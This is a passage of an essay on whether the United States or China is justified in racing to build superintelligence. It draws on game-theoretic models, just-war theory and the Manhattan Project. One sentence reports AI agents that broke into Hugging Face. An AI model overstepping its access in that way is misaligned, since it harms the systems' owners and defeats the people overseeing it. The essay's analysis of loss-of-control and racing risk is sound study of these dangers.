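4. If both race, both do worse by their own standards than if both had held back.
5. A justification that leaves everyone who acts on it worse off isn't a good one.

Therefore the fear justifies neither.

Critics often add that a government's faith in itself is weak evidence that it would rule well, and that the United States helped create the threat it now cites as its reason for racing. Proponents of racing have an answer to each argument, but some answers are better than others.

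### The argument from Beijing

A Chinese official might justify racing this way. Whoever builds superintelligence first may be able to dominate every other country permanently. American companies are trying to build it, and they are ahead. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and American politicians say openly that they want to win. Amodei has hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, which the Chinese Communist Party would see as a threat. When China fell behind in the past, Britain used steamships against it in the Opium War, and foreign powers then forced concessions from it for a century. An American victory under a president who recognizes no limit except his own morality could end China's independence for good. The official would conclude that China is justified in accepting some risk of catastrophe to build superintelligence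 first.

Chinese officials and state newspapers defended several of these steps in September 2026. On 9 September, responding to American agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" and trying to monopolize computing power, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against those companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

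Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later, which gave Chinese critics much more to quote. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) highlighted his hope that export controls and similar measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on 14 September that fearmongering and confrontation served nobody's interest. China Daily, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, accused Amodei and his allies of trying to blunt China's progress and compared them to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The China Daily editorial *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* had already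 made a similar complaint in May 2025, describing American chip controls as part of a long-term policy of containment.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, came closest to expressing the fear itself. In an essay described in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. Ideological security presumably includes the Party's hold on power, which outsiders have no duty to protect. But he also pointed out that American companies now have AI that can find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, and that this endangers China's critical infrastructure, a threat any government would worry about.

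These people asked for cooperation, praised open models and objected to rules that China had no part in writing. None of them said that China should race to superintelligence. State newspapers also have an interest in making American policy look aggressive. So the September statements show that Chinese leaders accept many premises of a lesser-evil argument for China to race, but not that they accept its conclusion.

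*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. A Chinese official could easily make the same argument by swapping the two countries' names. The claim about alignment risks would then be easier to defend than Amodei's original, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face two months earlier were American.

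### When both sides follow the same rule

One possible rule is that a state may race if it reasonably believes its rival's victory would be much worse than its own. Suppose both countries follow this rule, and each thinks the other's victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe. Each has an even chance of being first, whether both race or both hold back, but racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 25%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a side's own victory as 0, each side's expected loss is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.36, if both hold back. If both race, it is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.44. Each government should therefore prefer mutual restraint by its own values, even though they disagree about who ought to win.

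A country that expects to do well in a race has less reason to agree not to race. If America's much larger supply of chips meant that all-out competition would raise its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, its expected loss from a race would fall back to 0.36, and it would break even. China's expected loss would rise to 0.51.

The other reply borrows Glover's point that what matters is the effect of one's own act. If China will race whatever happens, the United States can't bring about mutual restraint by holding back alone, even though both countries would be better off if both held back.

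This is a good reply when other people neither know nor care what one does, but here only two states matter much, and each watches the other closely. When American leaders announce that they must race because a rival's victory would be intolerable, they also give their rival's leaders a reason to race. Any extra Chinese effort that results is a consequence of the American decision, so it counts under Glover's own method. Moral argument can't settle how large that effect is.

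### Can only one side be right?

A proponent can also deny that the two sides are in the same moral position. On 1 September 1939, Hitler falsely told the Reichstag that German troops were returning Polish fire. This did not weaken Poland's true claim of self-defence. Aggressors will misuse any rule that permits self-defence, but that doesn't make it a bad rule. Similarly, perhaps a state may race only if its rival's victory really would be much worse, not merely if it believes so. If rule by the CCP would be much worse, the United States may race and China may not, whatever officials in Beijing sincerely believe.

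Walzer and McMahan disagree about a similar question in war. Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, even if one side's war is unjust, so long as they respect limits such as the ban on attacking civilians. McMahan, most fully in *Killing in War* (2009), argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no such right. Both accept that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun can't plead self-defence, since the guard was entitled to reach for it. McMahan thinks the same reasoning applies to soldiers who fight for an unjust cause, but Walzer thinks war is different from robbery in this respect.

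If McMahan is right, two sides can do the same thing for the same stated reason, with only one of them justified. That would defeat premise 1 of the symmetry objection, because a state's justification would then depend on the truth about its rival rather than on its fear of that rival.

But the comparison with war also makes racing harder to justify. Poland had a just cause because Germany had invaded it. Neither the United States nor China has used advanced AI to attack the other's independence, so proponents of racing appeal instead to the rival's form of government. A bad government can still have a just cause. Stalin's was one of the worst in history, yet it was right to resist the German invasion in 1941. A Chinese project that aimed only to prevent American domination might be legitimate self-defence, however badly the CCP treats its own citizens. And even soldiers with a just cause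 may not impose disproportionate harm on bystanders, and racing endangers nearly everyone.

McMahan also distinguishes the morality of war from the law of war. He thinks the law should, at least for now, treat soldiers on both sides alike. Nearly all of them believe their cause is just, and no impartial court can correct them in time. If the law gave a right to fight only to those with a just cause, almost everyone would claim it. A rule that allows a state to race only if it would govern better than its rival has the same defect, because each government judges its own case. The United States might judge correctly, but the two countries would race even if it didn't.

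### Two confident governments

Governments nearly always think well of themselves, so an observer learns very little when one does. Suppose a government whose victory would be better for the world has a 95% chance of believing that it would be, and a government whose victory would be worse has a 90% chance of believing that it would be better. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a government's victory would be better should raise that only to about 51% after learning that the government believes so.

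Proponents of racing can fairly answer that their case rests on more than confidence. Americans can publish hostile accounts of their government and vote it out, while the CCP censors its critics. An outside observer therefore needn't give the two sides' conflicting claims equal weight, since only the American ones have been open to challenge at home.

Open debate is a good check on claims about how the American government treats Americans, but a weaker one on claims about how it would treat foreigners if none of them could resist it. Someone in a third country might reasonably pay more attention to foreign policy, and notice that the United States has invaded Afghanistan and Iraq this century, whereas China's last major war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. But China has been much weaker than the United States for most of that time, so its record may reflect its limited opportunities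 more than its intentions. The two countries can still be compared, but proponents need evidence that a fair-minded Kenyan or Brazilian would accept, and evidence about freedom at home is only part of that.

Each side also tends to suspect the worst of the other. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, as saying that Americans always assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. The same could be said of China's security minister, who runs a spy agency and accuses foreign spies of using AI to harvest Chinese secrets. In the same article, industry analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no American company would slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next model suggests that Ma was too cynical about that company,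 and Americans may likewise be too cynical about some Chinese offers to cooperate.

### Provocation and self-defence

American policy may have made China more dangerous. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Proponents of racing would then cite such a move as proof that they had been right about China.

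A person who provokes someone doesn't lose every right of self-defence. If a man insults a stranger and the stranger pulls a knife, the man may defend himself. Under American criminal law, even someone who starts a fistfight can typically regain the right of self-defence if he backs away and makes it clear that he has stopped, or if his opponent escalates to deadly force. He generally loses the right if he picked the fight to have an excuse for hurting his opponent.

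By these standards, the United States may still protect itself against China. Refusing to sell a rival the best chips isn't an attack, and it would be strange if a country had to arm its competitor to keep its right of self-defence. China has also been provocative, most obviously by threatening to take Taiwan by force. Most of the Americans who would suffer under Chinese domination had no part in provoking anyone.

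Provocation mainly affects what a country must try before it races. Someone who helped start a quarrel has a stronger duty to try to end it peacefully, and more responsibility for any bystanders who get hurt. The United States would therefore need to make China a serious offer of mutual restraint before it could justify racing by pointing to China's racing. An agreement to hold talks is a start, but it falls short of that offer.

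It would be hard to design an agreement that China could accept. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power (WYSO). In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, objects to any system of governance that would lock in existing advantages. An equal slowdown would do that, since it would leave the Americans ahead. Washington might have to make a concession, such as relaxing some chip controls in exchange for inspections, but those are the controls that Amodei most wants to keep.

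How the threat arose also affects how much good racing can do. If China would slow down in response to American restraint, then part of the danger from China exists only because America is racing, and America can't count protection against that part as a benefit of racing. This is why racing was much harder to justify in the illustrative comparison once the rival slowed down too.

### What "they are racing" can justify

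A democratic victory could be much better for the world than a Chinese one even if every official in Beijing sincerely disagreed, so the symmetry objection gives no reason to think that the two outcomes are equally good. The case for racing then has to rest on the difference between those outcomes, and on evidence that racing would change who wins at an acceptable risk. The fact that a rival is racing is a reason to think that holding back alone would have serious drawbacks, but it would be just as much a reason for two dictatorships, or for two democracies that distrusted each other.

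Governments also need a rule they can defend in public, and they should judge it by what happens when both sides follow it. If each side may race whenever it thinks the other would govern worse, both will race. Suppose instead that each must offer to hold back as long as the other verifiably does the same, and may race only if the other refuses or cheats. Then neither races, and neither has to pretend that its rival is as good as itself. The rule also doesn't leave a country defenceless, because its duty to hold back ends if the other side cheats.

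This rule would be hard to apply. A country only a few months behind might cheat and take the lead before inspectors noticed, and a government that wanted to race could insist that no inspection was good enough. But an American and a Chinese negotiator could both propose the rule, whereas neither could expect the other to accept a rule under which only one of their countries may race.

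## Does racing make the rival race?

Whether the United States should hold back depends partly on how China would respond, and China's response depends on what it expects the United States to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other in this way, and two of its simple games might fit this situation.

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the usual argument for racing assumes this structure.

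In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other side to. Mutual racing is stable, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back, but so is mutual restraint, which neither side would gain by breaking.

American racing could make China race if the contest is a trust dilemma, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, because then China will race whatever the United States does.

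### How the payoffs change the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think proponents of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. They start with that game and then change two of its payoffs. The table shows a country's payoff from each outcome. Only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter.

| | Proponents' view | After adding catastrophic risk | After doubting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
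| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Race | Either |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Race |

They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they think proponents underestimate the danger. For example, if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. They also list catastrophes, such as a preventive war, that could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

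This change makes a race more regrettable but doesn't reduce the incentive to race. By racing, a country still gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

The temptation to race goes away only when the payoff for racing alone is lowered to 3. At that point, a country that is certain its rival will hold back is indifferent between racing and holding back, but any doubt makes racing the better choice.

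There is good reason to lower the payoff for racing alone further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the added catastrophic risk only when both countries race, but a country that races alone could also lose control of its AI. If racing alone were worth 2, the game would be a true trust dilemma, and a country should hold back as long as it thought its rival was less than 50% likely to race. But the same risk should also lower the payoff for holding back alone, since a catastrophe caused by the rival would affect everyone. A country would then need more confidence in its rival before it held back.

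All three versions favour racing against a rival that is sure to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If mutual racing were worth less than 0, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

They also think the case is unrealistic, because holding back makes a rival substantially less likely to race. A country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief that the rival will race could then be self-fulfilling.

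A country facing a determined rival has another option besides racing or giving in. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state threatens to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might slow everyone down for a while. But better algorithms and chips would eventually let countries do without the enormous data centres that make easy targets. If data centres became too secure to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether this would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war.

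### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Proponents of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, the contest must be a trust dilemma.

On these assumptions, a government would see its rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the project early with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, gambling that the rival wouldn't start a nuclear war over a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be too big to hide. Or China might believe that it could win the race,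 in which case the contest would be close and the United States could lose.

A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI and then preserve its political system. Katzke and Futerman think AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. They conclude that both countries would rather nobody built superintelligence, even if neither cared about the rest of humanity.

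But they also give an example in which a self-interested country builds risky AI. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling its AI. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the AI and then either dominate the United States or lose control, outcomes the United States considers equally bad. Building the AI carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so the United States builds it. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the United States would hold back. Mutual restraint therefore requires each government both to prefer it and to have good reason to expect the other to comply.

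How confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two figures, but their definition of a trust dilemma requires this order.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If each country got only 3 when both held back, that threshold would rise to 50%. Countries therefore need less trust in each other to avoid a race when both think racing is more dangerous.

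Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. They cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal secrets that endanger the inspected country. This problem is smaller when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the rest of the economy doesn't depend on the technology behind the weapon. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need data centres far larger than most civilian ones. This seems too optimistic, because Alibaba and the leading American laboratories pursue superintelligence by improving the same models that they sell to customers. An inspector who found a huge data centre would still have to work out what it was for.

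The argument is strongest against someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to overwhelm even nuclear powers. Many people in Washington want only a general lead in technology and don't assume AI will be that powerful, so they don't have to accept that racing would be suicidal. For them the contest could still be a prisoner's dilemma, though with less at stake.

### When both sides could hold back

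In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Suppose getting AGI first is worth 10 and getting it second is worth 2. At equal speeds, each country has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. Accelerating alone therefore adds 2 to its expected payoff, which is 25% of the 8-point difference between first and second. If the expected harm from unsafe AGI, which falls on both countries, is less than 2, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is more than 2, mutual restraint is also stable.

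In both games, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to. This follows largely from Abraham and colleagues' assumption that once one country accelerates, both bear the full expected harm, and the second can join in without adding to it. If two racers are more dangerous than one, a country may do better to stay out even while its rival accelerates. In the example, it should stay out if joining would add more than 2 points of expected harm.

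They also consider a longer contest, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries profit from their AI until it does. Suppose the expected harm is 1, so that accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives. If there is a 50% chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable only if it earns each country at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10%, restraint needs to earn only about 0.11 more. So people who think AGI is imminent should find it harder to trust a rival, because there is little time left to punish cheating or enjoy the rewards of cooperation. And it isn't clear that restraint would earn more, since the faster country would presumably have better products to sell.

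*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), similarly finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either pauses to make its AI safe or races, and a state that wins by racing faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state's best choice depends on how far ahead it is, how much it would gain by winning, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how predictable the contest is.

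They measure a catastrophe against the value of winning, but it is easy to convert their results to T, the badness of rival control. If the winner takes everything and the two states are evenly matched, their formulas give these results:

| | Only mutual racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| More predictable contest | T above 0.39 | T from 0.10 to 0.39 | T below 0.10 |
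| Less predictable contest | T above 0.57 | T from 0.32 to 0.57 | T below 0.32 |

Someone who thinks rival control would be 30% as bad as a catastrophe therefore faces a trust dilemma in the more predictable contest, where they should race only if the rival does. In the less predictable contest, they should pause even if the rival races, because cutting corners improves their chance of winning less.

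The results change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and the contest is predictable. The leader should pause even against a racing rival if T is below about 0.43, because it will probably win anyway. But the state behind should race against a paused leader if T is above about 0.22, since cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If both states put T at 0.3, the leader pauses and the state behind races. This counts against the hope that China would copy American restraint, because an American pause could make racing more attractive to China by giving it a real chance to catch up.

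These thresholds also depend on the generous assumption that pausing removes all risk from a state's own AI. A pause that only reduced the risk from 15% to 10% would be much less attractive. The model also treats each country as a single person who decides once. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

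Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people are more worried about losing control of AI. They point out that 28 countries signed a declaration in 2023 about the dangers, and that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. But most of their evidence comes from the United States and its allies, whereas the model requires both governments to be worried. American policy has also moved the other way since Trump repealed Biden's order on AI safety.

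### How fear of a rival makes AI less safe

So far, T has affected only whether a country races. It may also affect how recklessly countries race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model of several teams competing to build the first AI.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. At a safety level of 0.7, for instance, the chance of disaster is 30%.

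A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values another team's success depends on its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same as T.

Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by 0.3, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a nearly 30% chance of success.

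If enmity is 1, letting the leader win is worth nothing to the follower, so the follower risks disaster to try to win. The leader has to reduce its own safety to stay ahead, and it is secure only when its safety level falls to 0.3, where the follower would have to abandon all precautions to beat it. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

If enmity is 0.5, the follower values the leader's success half as much as its own. The leader's 60% chance of success is then worth 0.3 to the follower, slightly more than it could get by gambling. So the follower doesn't compete, the leader keeps its safety level at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

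In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The lead and the technology are the same in all these cases, so the danger differs only because of how bad each team thinks the other's victory would be.

This complicates the lesser-evil argument. In the expected-loss formula, a higher T made racing look better without changing the chance of catastrophe. In this model, a higher T also makes catastrophe more likely, because competitors take fewer precautions when they dread each other's victory. Anyone who assumes a high T when deciding whether to race should therefore also assume a higher chance of catastrophe.

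The lost precautions are just as dangerous if, as a proponent may reply, Chinese control really could be that bad and the fear of it is not a mistake. The example also shows that the follower's fear matters as well as the leader's, because the follower decides whether to take the gamble and a leader determined to win has to respond. If the United States is ahead, its margin for safety depends partly on how much China's leaders dread an American victory. American politicians who promise to dominate China may therefore be reducing the time their own laboratories can spend on safety.

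Armstrong and colleagues also find, surprisingly, that knowing more about one's rivals can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its position must weigh a slightly better chance of winning against a definite increase in risk when it decides whether to cut precautions. When everyone knows that two teams are nearly level, the leader can take almost no precautions without losing its lead. American and Chinese laboratories are closer to the second situation, since public tests show their models are only months apart.

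This creates a problem for arms control, because a government needs to know whether its rival is obeying an agreement, but inspectors who find that out may also learn how close the rival is to winning. Adding teams also increases the danger, and with five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects and building trust between them, though merging the American laboratories would make it easier for one person to use the laboratories' AI to seize power.

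The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that teams can't agree to stop, that all of them feel the same enmity, and that a team can always gain speed by giving up safety. Its percentages are not predictions about real laboratories, but the effect of enmity doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As long as precautions take time, the more a competitor fears its rival, the more of them it will be willing to give up.

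### Whether American policy has provoked China

The clearest evidence that fear of a race makes a country race comes from the United States. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that the CCP was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it didn't become law. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. There is little sign that the Chinese state was racing to AGI at the time, but the belief that it was racing strengthened the case for weaker American rules.

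It is much harder to show that American policy has had the same effect on China. Chinese officials plainly resent the chip controls, but that doesn't show that the controls have made China race. Chinese companies have begun to talk about superintelligence, as Alibaba did in 2025. This came after American leaders had spent more than a year describing AI as a race, but Alibaba might have been copying its American competitors.

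If chip controls and talk of victory reliably provoked China into a race to superintelligence, we might expect clearer signs of it after four years of controls. The lack of such signs is some evidence against the self-fulfilling prophecy, though weak, because the controls also deprived China of the chips it would need, so it may be hard to tell whether its government doesn't want to race or can't.

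Critics of a moratorium think China would press ahead whatever the United States did. Roussel and colleagues quote an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which cites Alibaba's investment plan and argues that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". China's history gives this view some support. In 2017, five years before the US chip controls, the State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Economic growth and an ageing population also give China reasons to want AI that have nothing to do with the United States.

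These are good reasons to expect China to keep developing AI, but much weaker reasons to expect it to take extra risks to reach superintelligence first. A country that wants factory robots and better care for its old people can get most of that from AI it knows how to control. It needs to reach superintelligence first only if it fears what someone else would do with it, and American policy can affect that fear.

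The missile gap is a rough parallel. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead, and the Soviet arsenal then grew faster than American analysts expected. This is consistent with the American buildup having provoked the Soviet one, though the Soviet Union might have built the missiles anyway once it had a better design.

Some American policies are probably more likely to provoke China than others. Chip controls may frighten China's leaders, but they also slow China down, which could justify the risk. Boasting frightens them without slowing China down or speeding up American laboratories. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An official in Beijing could reasonably read this as a plan to keep China behind permanently. Rendall and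 colleagues urge the United States to avoid provoking a race, and it would sacrifice little by starting with how its leaders talk.

Nobody knows how likely China is to slow down if the United States does, but even a modest chance affects the case for racing. In the first illustrative comparison, the threshold for T was 0.27 if China was certain to keep its pace and 0.9 if it was certain to slow down too. The threshold is about 0.34 if there is a one in four chance that China would slow down, and about 0.44 if the chance is even.

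## What does the Manhattan Project show?

The Manhattan Project is the closest historical precedent for the lesser-evil argument. The scientists who began work on the atomic bomb thought it would be a terrible weapon, but they feared that Nazi Germany would build it first. Germany had given up on a bomb by the time the American effort was properly under way. The Allies became sure of this only late in the war, but they still finished the bomb and used it on Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project when he heard that there was no German bomb to fear, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

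### The race against Germany

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in the United States, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

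According to Makhijani, the émigré scientists who shaped the project all joined mainly because Germany had first-rate physicists who presumably understood what fission could do. But the émigrés had little direct evidence of a German bomb project. Rotblat explained in *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that once British calculations showed that a bomb was feasible, it seemed natural to assume that German scientists had reached the same conclusion.

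Germany had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. It continued research but never started an industrial programme. Writers disagree about why. Rotblat blamed mistaken calculations and faulty experiments. The Federation of American Scientists says German physicists quietly played down the possibility of a bomb so that they wouldn't have to give one to Hitler. The London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* supports the view that the physicists wanted to build a reactor instead. On any of these accounts, the Manhattan Project had nothing to do with the German decision. With hindsight, the Allied race didn't change who got the bomb first, because Germany would not have got it anyway.

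The Allies took about two years to be sure of this. British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany wasn't going to get a bomb, the Federation says, but they didn't try hard to tell the Americans, who didn't accept what they heard. Preston (2017) describes Allied intelligence as fragments from many sources, which analysts read with the worst case in mind. Rotblat gave an example in a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*). When the Germans began building strange structures on the Channel coast, intelligence officers suspected that they were preparing to bombard London with radioactive material. James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists in America, asked Rotblat to check, and Rotblat calculated that Germany couldn't make nearly enough of it.

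General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos mission to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. In a comment on Wellerstein's 2012 post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Stan Norris says that Groves was finally convinced around the beginning of December, and that he tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working.

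Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The United States carried out the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July. American bombs destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later, killing well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians.

Groves expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build its own atomic bomb, and President Truman thought it would never build one. The Soviet Union took four years, and its test in August 1949 led the United States to start a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

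### Why Rotblat joined and why he left

Early in 1939, while working in Warsaw, Rotblat found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. He saw that this could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, but he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he didn't think scientists should make weapons of mass destruction. That August he asked his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein found no errors in Rotblat's rough calculations. He refused to advise Rotblat, but said that he would not do such work himself.

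Rotblat had by then taken up a fellowship with Chadwick in Liverpool, and he got back there two days before the war began. His wife, Tola, had stayed in Warsaw after a medical procedure. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat decided that the danger outweighed his scruples. By the end of the year he was doing experiments for a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat justified the work to himself as deterrence. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him recalling how he convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use it, even against Germany.

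The deterrence justification is narrower than the argument for racing to build advanced AI, because a deterrent can come second as long as it exists before the enemy can exploit its lead. Proponents of racing think being second in AI could mean permanent defeat, so they can't settle for a deterrent that arrives a year late.

Rotblat later decided his reasoning had been foolish, because threats would not have worked on Hitler. He thought Hitler's last order from the Berlin bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, even if the Allies would retaliate against Germany. If so, the only real protection was to keep Hitler from getting a bomb. The Allies also tried this, most famously by sabotaging a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactor research. The nearest equivalents for AI are export controls and better security against theft.

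Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, in early 1944. The scale of the American effort soon made him doubt that Germany, in the middle of a war, could match it. But in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he kept working because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

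Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article about leaving the project, that Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' in March 1944 and said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. Rotblat was also talking to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who worried that the bomb would lead to an arms race between East and West.

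Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave the project. The head of security at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file drew on his meetings with a woman in Santa Fe, which Chadwick had permitted but which broke a security rule. But Rotblat could show that the agents had recorded dates and places for conversations that never happened, and the security chief admitted that the file was worthless.

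He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat told The New York Review of Books that officials had threatened him with arrest if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box containing his research notes and letters vanished from a train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. Because of the spying accusation, the United States didn't let him in again until 1964, according to a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

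### How reliable is his account?

Rotblat didn't tell this story in public until 1985, after an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he warned readers that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" that were not unimportant.

Rotblat's memory wasn't perfect. He remembered reaching Los Alamos in January 1944, but Norris found that Groves's appointment book lists him in Washington on 25 February. The same records put Groves at Los Alamos twice in March, so the dinner could have taken place when Rotblat said it did.

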